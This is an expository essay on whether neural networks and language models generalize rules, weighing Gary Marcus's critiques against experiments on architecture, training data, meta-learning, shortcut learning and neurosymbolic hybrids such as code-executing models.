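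*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* makes a related complaint about the phrase "stochastic parrot", a label from 2021 for systems that merely recombine their training text. The essay separates seven claims that people make using the phrase. The one closest to Marcus's is that the apparent competence of language models is brittle pattern-matching. The essay judges this claim to have been flawed from the start and to be doubtful or refuted by now.

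Marcus has changed his position little. In a 2024 review of his best-known article on the subject, *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he went through its claims one by one and marked most of them "still true". He would have updated the examples and slightly softened the title. In November 2026, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he still described language models as unreliable and cited studies in which companies saw no return on their spending, though he acknowledged that "there is an argument that things are improving".

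### Mathematics in 2026

Arithmetic used to be one of Marcus's best examples of what language models get wrong. In *Math is hard* (2023), he discussed a model that had trained on 50 million arithmetic problems and still got many multiplications wrong. He wrote that 70 percent accuracy might be good enough for free throws, but 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029.

Three years later language models were solving open problems in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see one of the problems, on the growth of certain Ramsey numbers, solved in his lifetime. The ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*. In October OpenAI released 372 more papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expected them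 to bring practical benefits once people understood their ideas. On 20 November Aaronson reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that day a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's models and written in 17.4 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean.

None of these proofs could have been in the training data, so the models went beyond their examples in at least one sense. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that the result relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that people had built over years. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not carry over to much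 else.

The strongest part of this reply concerns checking. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some step only once in a hundred attempts. With a program that recognises a correct proof, 500 independent attempts succeed with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Without such a program, the same model gives a wrong answer 99 times out of 100, and nobody can tell which attempt was correct. No program like Lean exists to check whether a pin leaves a hole in a carrot, or whether to wear a bathing suit to court. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of reliability elsewhere than the difficulty of mathematics suggests.

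The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models that write proofs belong to the same families that answer questions about dining tables. Human guidance doesn't show that a system lacks generality either, since most mathematicians also work with advisers and colleagues. De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding, but their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't bear on what the models can do.

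Gowers was impressed, but in August he thought language models were still not better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, because at their speed they would otherwise have produced far more results. OpenAI's 372 papers appeared two months later, so his argument is weaker now.

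## Does the fault lie in the architecture, the training or the data?

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models changed in size, training and the text they learned from, so their progress on Marcus's prompts can't show which change mattered. A controlled experiment would change one factor and hold the others fixed. The architecture is the arrangement of a network's units, including which weights they share. Training covers the loss, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and the way researchers arrange examples into tasks. The data are the examples themselves.

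In the copying task, Mitchell and Bowers fixed the failure by adding weight sharing and changing nothing else. Marcus's network also copied everything correctly when its training examples included the odd numbers, though no new numbers were then left to test it on. Since either change was enough, the failure depended on both the lack of shared weights and a digit that never varied in training, and it would be arbitrary to blame only one. In practice, it matters more which change is available. Adding the missing examples works if someone knows what is missing and the list is finite, but no training set contains strings of every length.

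The architecture can also limit how much more data helps. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with ReLU networks of twelve hidden units, which can bend at most twelve times, however much data they are trained on. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved where the network placed its bends.

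### Longer strings and different memories

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 models to compare architectures on fifteen tasks with strings of symbols. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They used the same kinds of strings and the same loss for every architecture, and tried several learning rates and ten sets of starting weights for each.

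The hierarchy in the title, which Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956, ranks such tasks by the memory they need. Deciding whether a string contains an even number of b's requires remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd, however long the string is. Reversing a string requires remembering all of it, but a stack, which gives access only to its top item, is enough. Writing a string out twice requires a tape, whose entries can be read in any order.

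The simplest network compared was a recurrent network (RNN) like Elman's, which applies the same weights to every symbol. An LSTM is an RNN with a more elaborate state that can keep counts. Delétang and colleagues also tested RNNs with a stack or a tape, and transformers. The table gives the percentage of symbols that each architecture's best run got right on the longer strings. Guessing gives 50 percent, or 20 percent for sorting.

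| Task | RNN | LSTM | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of b's even? | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reverse the string | 62 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 62 |
| Write the string twice | 50 | 58 | 53 | 100 | 53 |
| Add two binary numbers | 50 | 56 | 53 | 100 | 54 |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | 28 | 99 | 78 | 71 | 92 |
| Tasks solved, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 2 |

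A score of at least 90 counts as solving a task. The RNNs followed the hierarchy closely, and a network's type of memory largely predicted which rules it could apply to longer strings. When Delétang and colleagues looked inside the networks, they found that the one with a stack had learned to reverse a string as a programmer would, by putting each symbol on the stack and then taking them off one by one.

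To find out whether data could make up for the architecture, they trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers on up to a hundred times as many strings. On the even-or-odd task, the score stayed between 50 and 52 percent. On reversal, the five-layer transformer's score fell from 62 to 57 percent with more data. The additional strings were no longer than the original ones, so they added no information about longer ones.

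The transformers have trouble partly because the codes for positions take new values in longer strings, and partly because of how they count. In one task, a marker moves around a circle of five places, and the network has to give its final place, which depends on how many steps of each kind the string contains. Attention weights add up to 1, so the transformer had learned to compute the fraction of symbols that were steps forward or back, instead of the number. One more step changes the fraction by 0.025 in a string of 40 symbols, but by only 0.002 in a string of 500, so the fractions for neighbouring counts become too close together for the network to separate with a cut-off.

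The RNN's perfect score on even-or-odd is consistent with the proof that gradient descent fails on parity, because that proof concerns parities over a secret subset of positions. In even-or-odd, every position counts and the RNN applies the same step at each one, so it only has to learn to switch between two states. The short strings in its training set probably made that step easy to learn.

But the right architecture is not enough by itself. When the training strings were shorter than 10 symbols, the network with a stack did not learn to reverse longer ones, perhaps because it could memorise the few short strings. The table shows only the best runs. On binary addition, the network with a tape averaged 74 percent over all the starting weights tried, so training often missed a solution that the architecture allowed. Results also differ between transformer designs. A version that wrote its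 output one symbol at a time, reading back what it had written, scored 100 percent on writing a string twice, compared with 53 percent for the version in the table.

### Same-or-different images

Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* describes experiments in which convolutional networks had to classify two irregular outlines in an image as identical or different. In 2018, the networks tested by Matthew Ricci, Junkyung Kim and Thomas Serre reached at most 75 percent accuracy on new images from the same collection. Accuracy fell further when the researchers made the shapes larger or moved them apart.

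Christina Funke and Judy Borowski then increased the number of layers from 6 to 50, and accuracy on the same collection rose above 90 percent. The earlier failure on this collection was therefore partly due to the architecture. But they did not test the deeper network on images from outside the collection, as Ricci's group had done. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers ran that kind of test on four networks, some set up like Funke and Borowski's. Thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often reduced accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance.

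Both results can be true because they measure different things. Depth helped a network sort images like those it had learned from, but the experiments give no sign that it produced a rule for sameness, which would also hold for thick outlines. Kopparti and Weyde's networks, which compared strings of digits, also gained only a little from extra layers, and did much better with units that compute differences.

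### Training on many small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training instead. They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights and biases on 100,000 small tasks. Each task contained a few example phrases from a tiny invented language, with their meanings, and new phrases to interpret. The words and rules changed from task to task, so the network had to work out each language from its examples. This approach is called meta-learning. The weights stayed fixed during the test.

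Lake and Baroni compared the network with people using a made-up language in which "dax" means a red circle and "wif" a green one. Putting "fep" after a word repeats its circle three times, and "kiki" swaps the parts on either side of it, so "wif kiki dax fep" means three red circles followed by a green one. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then got 80.7 percent of new phrases exactly right. The network averaged 82.4 percent when it picked answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, and 100 percent when it always gave its most probable answer. Some of its mistakes resembled people's, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in its training, at about the rate people made them.

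They also used an older test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, the word "jump" appears only by itself in training, and the test contains commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer got 99.27 percent of these commands wrong. After meta-learning, the error rate was 0.22 percent.

The difference is probably due to the shuffled meanings. In ordinary training a word always has the same meaning, so the network can store it in its weights. Lake and Baroni changed the meanings between tasks, so "jump" might mean "walk" in one task and "run" in the next. A stored meaning is then wrong most of the time, and the loss falls only if the network infers the meaning from the examples in the current task. Marcus's networks had practised only one earlier task and carried nothing over from one task to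 the next, while Lake and Baroni's had practised thousands.

Whether this is a change of training or of data depends partly on definitions. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, classify the method as a kind of pretraining, because each task enters the network with all its examples as one long input, and nothing in the network changes when it is given a new language. The experiment rules out the architecture as the sole cause of the "jump" failure more clearly than it separates the effects of training and data, though the control for architecture was imperfect, because Lake and Baroni adjusted how the transformer processed its examples on SCAN to handle longer sequences.

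They also reported that the method had a 100 percent error rate on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in a second test. They concluded that meta-learning would not enable a standard network to handle tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### How far the practice carries over

Goodale and Mascarenhas looked for failures closer to the practised tasks. They kept the examples from the comparison with people and replaced the test phrase with 100 random ones. The network interpreted 51 of them correctly for every assignment of words to colours, but got 25 wrong every time. On one phrase, it was right 62 percent of the time when the new colour was green, but 16 percent when it was yellow. The colours are arbitrary labels, so a network that applied the rules would have done equally well with both.

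Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the number of repetitions in the rule for "fep". The network could learn to repeat a circle between two and eight times, though less reliably towards eight, but it could not learn to repeat one nine times, or just once. Its practice tasks had contained only rules that produced two to eight circles. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it did not reliably learn to repeat a circle four times either, even though four is within that range. A person who knew the rules for three and five would presumably have no trouble with four, although nobody ran this test on people. Marcus's distinction between range and space fits the result well, except that here the missing item is a rule instead of a digit.

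Goodale and Mascarenhas's main objection is more philosophical. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that builds both sentences from the same symbols explains why the two abilities come together. A network may happen to have both, but nothing about it guarantees this. Lake and Baroni presented their results as an answer to this challenge, and Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that even perfect test scores do not provide the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. The objection is fair when the goal is a theory of the mind, but for someone who only needs a classifier that applies a rule correctly, the failures matter more than the missing guarantee. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also reports such failures in the network.

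Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, repeated the training with a transformer and an LSTM. On the standard test, the transformer scored 95.2 percent and the LSTM 87.8 percent. As phrases grew from two words to eight, all lengths within the range covered in training, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 64.5 percent and the LSTM's from 98.5 to 10.5 percent. The architecture therefore made a large difference even when the training was the same. Doubling the width of the transformer's layers from 128 to 256 added only about two percentage points, so size did not explain the remaining errors.

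The transformer also failed to combine rules it had mastered. Willkomm and colleagues gave it one rule, f, that reverses the order of its parts and another, g, that preserves it. It correctly answered every phrase that applied f three times, but none that applied f, then g, then f again. When they asked for the inner and outer parts of the same phrases separately, it got both right in 98.8 percent of cases. It also handled new pairings of familiar components, so it had learned more than a list of rules. Still, nobody knows how well people would do on these phrases.

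*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended the method to abstract spatial puzzles that require combining changes to shapes. Willkomm and colleagues report that removing two-step combinations from the practice tasks cut accuracy on three-step combinations from 87 to 21 percent. Meta-learning therefore seems to help a network handle new rules that resemble the ones it practised, just as ordinary training helps it handle new examples that resemble its training examples. Which new rules are similar enough depends on the practice tasks.

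### When two rules fit every example

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe failures that begin in the data. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training examples and on similar test cases but fails when conditions change. In their example, a fully connected network with three layers had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere.

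The same thing can happen with a threshold rule. Suppose each image is a 20-by-20 grid of black pixels with some white square dots on it, and the intended rule is "yes if there are more than 5 dots". In training, every dot is two pixels wide. Images with 2, 3 or 4 dots are labelled "no", and images with 7, 8 or 9 dots are labelled "yes". The first group has 8, 12 or 16 white pixels, and the second has 28, 32 or 36. The rule "yes if there are more than 22 white pixels" therefore agrees with the intended rule on every training image.

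The two rules give different answers when the dots change size. The brightness rule wrongly gives a yes for three dots of three by three pixels, which total 27 white pixels, and a no for eight one-pixel dots, which total 8. A million more training images with dots of the original size would not help, because both rules would fit all of them.

Gradient descent has a clear preference here, as it would with Guan's dark and light images. If the dots can appear anywhere, each pixel is white in about 8 percent of the yes images and 3 percent of the no images, so a single unit ends up adding up the white pixels. A small convolutional network could count the dots instead. For each pixel p, with l the pixel to its left and a the pixel above, it would compute

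max(0, p − l − a)

where white is 1 and black is 0. This is 1 only at the top left corner of a dot, so the sum over the image is the number of dots, as long as they don't touch, and a cut-off at 5.5 completes the rule. The network has suitable weights available, but the examples give it no reason to prefer them.

Two more images are enough to separate a rule based on the number of dots from one based on brightness. One has three large dots and is labelled no, and the other has eight tiny dots and is labelled yes. The first has more white pixels, so no rule of the form "yes above a certain brightness" fits both. Another remedy is to change the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the positions of the stars and moons, because its design makes it largely indifferent to where a shape appears.

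In *How intelligent are convolutional neural networks?*, Yan and Zhou (2017) kept the network design fixed and changed the training images. In one task, the network had to distinguish pictures of exactly three objects from pictures of one, two, four or five, which is an interval rule on a count. The objects varied in size and shade, so brightness was a poor guide to their number. When the training pictures contained triangles, squares and balls, the network was nearly perfect on shapes absent from training.

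Better training data fixed the network's failures at counting but only some of its failures at symmetry. To teach it symmetry, Yan and Zhou altered each training picture just enough to reverse its correct label, tested the network on the altered pictures, added them to the training set and repeated the procedure with new alterations. People often grasped the idea after a few dozen pictures, but the network needed about ten thousand times as many examples and still made obvious mistakes on pictures unlike its training set.

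Outside the laboratory, shortcuts are harder to spot because nobody knows in advance what they are. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. They found that adding more data rarely removes shortcuts, since a larger collection from the same sources usually has the same regularities.

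### What a failed network can prove

Some researchers generalized from the convolutional networks that could not judge sameness. Puebla told Quanta Magazine that such networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, but Funke urged caution about claims that deep convolutional networks in general cannot learn the concept.

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that a network's success shows a task is learnable, but its failure shows only that this network failed with this data set, training procedure and loss, in the hands of these researchers. Another combination might have succeeded. Since networks as a class can represent practically any mapping from inputs to outputs, only a mathematical proof can show that a task is beyond them, and such proofs exist for a few cases. For example, the 50-layer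 network succeeded on images that the 6-layer network had failed on.

The argument also applies to Delétang and colleagues' study, as they acknowledge. They could not find weights that let a transformer reverse long strings, but that does not prove that none exist. Still, thousands of failures with different learning rates, sizes and position encodings are better evidence that no such weights exist than a single failure would be.

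Much of Marcus's 1998 claim still stands, because he traced the failure to training independence, which holds for any number of hidden units and any learning rate. Brugiapaglia and colleagues later proved a related result. Both results concern a particular kind of network, trained in a particular way on examples with a particular gap. The successes above don't contradict them, because weight sharing changes the kind of network, meta-learning changes the training, and varied examples close the gap.

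Marcus's broader view that deep learning is the wrong tool for common-sense inference is easier to challenge, because it rests mainly on observed failures. A failure of GPT-2 is evidence about later models only to the extent that they share its cause. Likewise, a correct answer from a later model does not show that the model learned the rule, as the thicker outlines made clear.

The table sorts the failures by the factor whose change repaired them, or most probably would.

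| Failure | Most likely cause | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Copying odd numbers after training on even ones | Architecture and data together | Weight sharing repairs it, and so do odd numbers in the training set |
| Judging whether two new strings of digits are equal | Architecture | Units that compute differences raised accuracy from about 50 to 100 percent on the same examples |
| Missing a spike where training signals were silent | Architecture and data together | Shared weights with max pooling repair it, and so do training spikes at every position |
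| Classifying a bag by the absence of bait | Data | Bait in every negative training bag made the wrong rule fit perfectly |
| Learning parity over 30 secret positions | Training | The proof covers gradient descent with any architecture, and solving equations finds the rule from the same examples |
| Comparing close numbers far beyond the training range | Training and architecture | The loss hardly rewards exact cancelling, and saturated units hide small differences; the Neural Status Register repairs both |
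| Continuing x² beyond the training range | Architecture and data together | The examples leave the continuation open, and the activation function determines it |
| Losing to trees on tables with useless columns | Architecture, when the network learns from one table | Trees and the FT-Transformer cope better with the same columns, though pretraining on many tables also helps |
| Applying rules to much longer strings | Architecture | A stack or tape helped, and a hundred times more data did not |
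| Judging sameness with thicker outlines | Unsettled | Extra layers helped only on images like those in training |
| Learning to repeat a circle nine times | Data | Success followed the rules that the practice tasks contained |
| GPT-2's and GPT-3's common-sense errors | Unknown | Later models differed in size, training and text at once |
| Ranking 9.11 above 9.9 | Data | Dates and version numbers in the training text follow a competing rule |
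| Subtracting the five small kiwis | Probably data | School problems seldom contain a number that the answer does not need |
| Copying long, repetitive strings | Architecture | A different code for positions greatly extended copying in small transformers |

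## Does adding explicit rules to a network fix the failure?

Several repairs in the last section worked because a designer built part of the rule into the network, such as a unit that computes a difference. Marcus (2020) generalized this idea in *The Next Decade in AI*, proposing a hybrid system that combines neural networks with the explicit operations of ordinary programs.

Those operations depend on variables and on binding, which gives a variable its current value. In "say yes if x is greater than 5", the comparison works for any number bound to x because it is built into the processor and doesn't have to be learned. Marcus considered such operations the only known way to handle abstract knowledge reliably. He also called them a partial solution because they do not explain how a system learns, which is the part deep learning addresses.

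The hybrid was the first of four parts in Marcus's proposal. The second was a large store of general knowledge, much of it about causes, with a basic framework for time, space and causality built in. The third was reasoning, so that a system can work out facts instead of having to memorise them. The fourth was what Marcus calls a cognitive model, a record of the present situation that changes as things happen. If six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, a system with such a record changes its count from 6 to 4 to 7, whereas GPT-2 answered 17.

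Marcus also asked his seven-year-old whether an elephant would fit on the mat in the sentence "The cat is on the mat." The boy answered that it depended on the size of the mat. He noticed that the sentence left out the mat's size, one of the two sizes this threshold question depends on.

Marcus could point to much less progress on the last three parts than on the first. Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about who knew what in *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after engineers had translated the story into logic by hand. Marcus, Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue had written general axioms about containers, meant to let a program infer that water leaves a lidded kettle only through the spout, but Marcus knew of no system that could learn such axioms.

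### Reading the number, then applying the cut-off

Suppose a camera watches a thermometer in a cold store, and an alarm should sound above 5 degrees. In a hybrid, a network turns the picture into a number r, and a program contains the line

alarm if r > 5

The program needs no examples to find the cut-off, and changing it to 4 means editing one character. The comparison is exact for every value of r, but r itself is an estimate. If the reading errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the true temperature is a distance d from the cut-off, then

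P(wrong answer) = Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With s = 0.3 degrees, the alarm fails to sound 37 percent of the time at 5.1 degrees, 16 percent at 5.3 and 2 percent at 5.6. If temperatures are spread evenly from 0 to 10 degrees, it gives the wrong answer in about 2.4 percent of all cases.

A network that learned the cut-off from 1,000 evenly spaced examples would add an error of at most 0.05 percent. An explicit rule removes that very small error but leaves the large error in the readings, so for a single cut-off inside the training range, better readings would help far more than a better rule.

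An exact rule is more useful for comparing large numbers, where a network's weights have to cancel almost perfectly. A program that receives 100,003 and 100,001 always orders them correctly. But if a network reads each number with a random error of about 0.1 percent, the readings are off by about 100, and comparing them exactly is little better than guessing. Reading digit by digit is safer, since a network with 99 percent accuracy per digit reads both six-digit numbers correctly about 89 percent of the time.

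Hybrids can also learn from less data, as Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) reports. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, used a network to recognise objects in a scene and a program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one, which amounts to comparing two distances. By her account, a network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many and reached 92 percent with a hundredth.

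### Exactness at the moment of answering

Rocha and colleagues, whose networks could not continue x² beyond the training range, propose that a system will succeed on an input outside that range only if what it computes is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. The model's parts and operations must correspond to those of the process, so that the two agree on every possible input and not only on the training examples. A program that evaluates x² meets this condition, apart from rounding, but a ReLU network fitted to x² does not, however small its error between −3 and 3.

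A system meets the criterion if it uses an exact rule when it answers, even if it found that rule by gradient descent. An exact calculation of a probability passes, although its result lies between 0 and 1. Rounding a network's output to 0 or 1 is not enough, because the boundary stays where training put it.

Rocha and colleagues add the rule that, in systems with several parts, a result inherits the limits of every fitted part it passes through. The alarm depends on the thermometer reader, so it inherits the reader's errors. In one of their experiments, the right answer depended only on the distance from a centre, and the networks received only that distance, so direction could not affect their output. These networks' error stayed close to 0.05 at new angles but was 4.88 at new distances, where ordinary networks had an error of 2.42. Knowing the design was enough to predict that new distances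 would cause trouble and new angles would not.

Errors also accumulate along a path. If stage k adds an error of at most εₖ and multiplies the error it receives by at most Lₖ, the total error obeys

eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖeₖ₋₁

If each stage doubles the error it receives and adds 0.0001 of its own, the total error can reach about 105 after 20 stages, whereas it stays at zero if every stage is exact.

Adding logical rules to a system is not enough to fix the failure. Logic Tensor Networks express logical rules in a continuous form, so that breaking a rule raises the loss. But neural networks still compute whether a statement such as "x is a parent of y" is true, including for people who were not in the training data, so the system still fails. Differentiable inductive logic programming avoids the failure because it uses gradient descent to search for a program, then keeps the program and discards the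 network. After training on the integers from 0 to 6, it produced a program that worked on integers of any size.

A third system, Tensor Logic, passes under one setting. It puts scores through a sigmoid with an adjustable temperature T:

σ(x, T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

Lowering T has the same effect as raising a unit's weight. A score of 0.5 gives 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.99 at T = 0.1. At T = 0 the curve becomes the perceptron's hard step and the rules hold exactly, but only for items that already have an entry in the system. A new person needs a new entry, which the fixed tables cannot add by themselves.

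All of these systems can still learn the wrong rule. Rocha and colleagues argue that a system that applies a wrong rule exactly will err in the same way everywhere, so the mistake is easier to find.

### Which distant questions have an answer

Rocha and colleagues also claim that only an exact model can identify which questions its data are sufficient to answer. They tested this with the function sin(x² + y²), using 1,200 training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre and test points, or queries, at distances of 2.2 to 4.

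Let u = x² + y², the square of the distance. The training data covers u from 1 to 4.84, and a sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. At a distance of 3, u is 9, and subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which is within the training range, so the answer is already known. At a distance of 2.4, u is 5.76, and no whole number of periods brings it into that range. The data and the period therefore don't determine the answer, even though this query is much closer to the training examples. They determine the answers to 56.3 percent of the test queries.

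A program that searched through combinations of basic operations found the formula, and its error on the settled queries was about 10⁻¹⁶. Six neural networks trained on the same points had an error of 4.43 on those queries, although the function stays between −1 and 1. Disagreement between the networks, a common warning sign, was less than a quarter of the size of their error. A detector that flags queries far from the training data also flagged the settled queries, which were on average farther away than the others.

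The search program had a large advantage because sine was on its list of operations. When Rocha and colleagues removed it, the program returned a wrong formula without a warning, though the formula fitted the training data badly enough for a careful user to notice. The function also favors the argument, since few real quantities repeat so exactly. The experiment still establishes that distance from the examples is a poor measure of whether the examples determine an answer.

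### An explanation or a definition?

If "generalises" means "agrees with the true rule on every possible input", the criterion is nearly true by definition, because a model that always agrees with a rule computes that rule. Rocha and colleagues lean towards this strict meaning. They write that high accuracy on new cases would not refute them, and they ask instead for exact agreement on test cases chosen to cause failure.

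With a looser meaning, the criterion is false for the simplest threshold rule. A unit that learns a cut-off of 5.003 instead of 5 does not compute the true rule, but it correctly classifies every number outside the gap between the two, however large. Rocha and colleagues allow for a similar case, in which the true function and the network both level off, so the error stays small "even though nothing was learned about the region".

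The rule about paths is more useful because we can use it to predict which parts of a design will fail before anyone runs a test. It also fits a comparison by Li and colleagues on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI. They trained models of the same architecture either to write a program for each puzzle or to produce the answer grid directly. The models that wrote programs did better on puzzles that needed precise computation or several combined ideas, while the models that produced grids directly did better on fuzzier visual puzzles. This result came before the rule, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

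Rocha and colleagues say they have not proved the criterion, and they list results that would count against it. For example, a network might keep getting better, with more data or more weights, at extrapolating a rule its architecture cannot represent. Testing for this requires a known rule. Nobody can write down the process that generates correct answers about pins and carrots, so the criterion cannot show whether a language model has captured that process.

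### Language models that write and run code

The most widely used hybrids are language models that can run programs. Given a question, the model writes a short program, usually in Python. Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program, and the model uses the result in its answer. Gao and colleagues introduced one version, called program-aided language models, in 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it got 72 percent of the GSM8K school math problems right, more than much larger models of the time.

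A model that uses an interpreter still has to choose the rule. In the Apple study's problem about Oliver's kiwis, the model has to write 44 + 58 + 2 × 44, and the interpreter returns 190. If the model also subtracts the five small kiwis, the interpreter returns 185 just as reliably. Similarly, Python correctly evaluates 9.11 as less than 9.9, but that comparison gives the wrong answer if the question is which version of a program is newer.

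*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that writing code helped models almost entirely because a computer then ran it exactly, rather than because it made them set out their steps more clearly. On 40 kinds of algorithmic task, models that wrote code and had a computer run it scored 31.6 percentage points higher than models that reasoned in words. Models that wrote code but had to work out its result themselves scored only 0.15 points higher.

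The gain from writing programs grows with the length of the calculation. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), accuracy with reasoning in words fell from 69 percent on problems with two operations to 11 percent on problems with six. If each operation failed independently, accuracy at six would be about 33 percent, so the extra steps alone don't explain the drop. Models trained to write programs in Python or Lean stayed at 86 percent or higher at every length. All 500 Python programs ran without an error, so the wrong Python answers came from programs that calculated the wrong thing.

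Other comparisons mix the effect of code with other effects. Scientific American reported in 2025 that xAI's model Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and 38.6 percent with them. The tools included web search, so the difference doesn't show how much code alone helped.

*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2026) describes a Tufts University experiment that tested robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, a hybrid with an explicit planner succeeded in 95 percent of attempts, and the best purely neural model in 34 percent. With four blocks, which neither had practised, the hybrid succeeded in 78 percent and the neural models in none. The planner's rules are the same for any number of blocks, but four blocks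 take at least 15 moves instead of 7, which gives the robot more chances to make a physical mistake. Marcus points out that the researchers built the hybrid for this one purpose.

Theorem-proving systems are better protected from the network's mistakes. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, in which a language model guides a search through formal proofs and Lean checks them. The network influences which proofs the system tries, but Lean determines whether a proof is valid, so the network's mistakes only slow the search. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant, so errors in translating from ordinary language can still go undetected.

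Early language models were bad at translating ordinary language into formal language. In 2023 Marcus and Lenat had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object on a certain date into Cyc's formal language. The result looked right at first, but in one of its statements the date was touching the object.

### Who can claim the success?

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) takes these systems as support for his view. Neurosymbolic AI is the usual name for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2018 that recent progress came from taking in data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus replied that giving a model a Python interpreter is exactly that, and that companies were building this ability in instead of having the model learn it.

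In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus made the same argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a central component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, which he considers classical symbolic AI. This is weaker evidence than the experiment by Tong and colleagues, which measures what exact execution adds. Nearly all software uses such branches, including the software that trains and runs purely neural models, and the number of branches does not show how much they contribute to the agent's performance.

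The opposing view starts from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computing power had beaten methods that rely on people's knowledge of a subject, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In 2025 he told *Nature* that the lesson still held, and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

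A Python interpreter is symbolic, but nobody designed it for kiwi problems or cold stores. The language model learned from examples how to turn a question into a program, and it can learn from training when running one is worthwhile. On this reading, a general learner has picked up a general tool, and no one has had to write rules about the world. Marcus is right that engineers supplied the interpreter, but the network writes the programs it runs.

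In 2020, Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as Go and speech recognition, come from closed domains, while common sense is open-ended. That distinction was fair for the systems of that year, but it is harder to apply to language models, which learned to answer many open-ended questions from text alone.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a victory for symbols. Marcus wrote that a successful neural network would be a victory for symbols as well as for networks if parts of it corresponded to variables and operations on them, whatever its designers intended, and a defeat for symbols if no part did. He took the same view in 1998 of the network that copied one digit at a time. Under this test, a transformer that matches any word to its earlier occurrence might already count in his favor. His opponents have little chance of winning on these terms, because it would be extremely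 hard to show that nothing in a large network corresponds to a variable.

Marcus says that code execution delivers at most the first part of his programme. Stored knowledge is a harder case. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who will use any method that improves her robots, told Nature that Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea", because everyday rules have so many exceptions. A program can state the rule that a salad needs edible ingredients and apply it without error, but it has to get the fact that polyester is inedible from the network or from a list that someone wrote.
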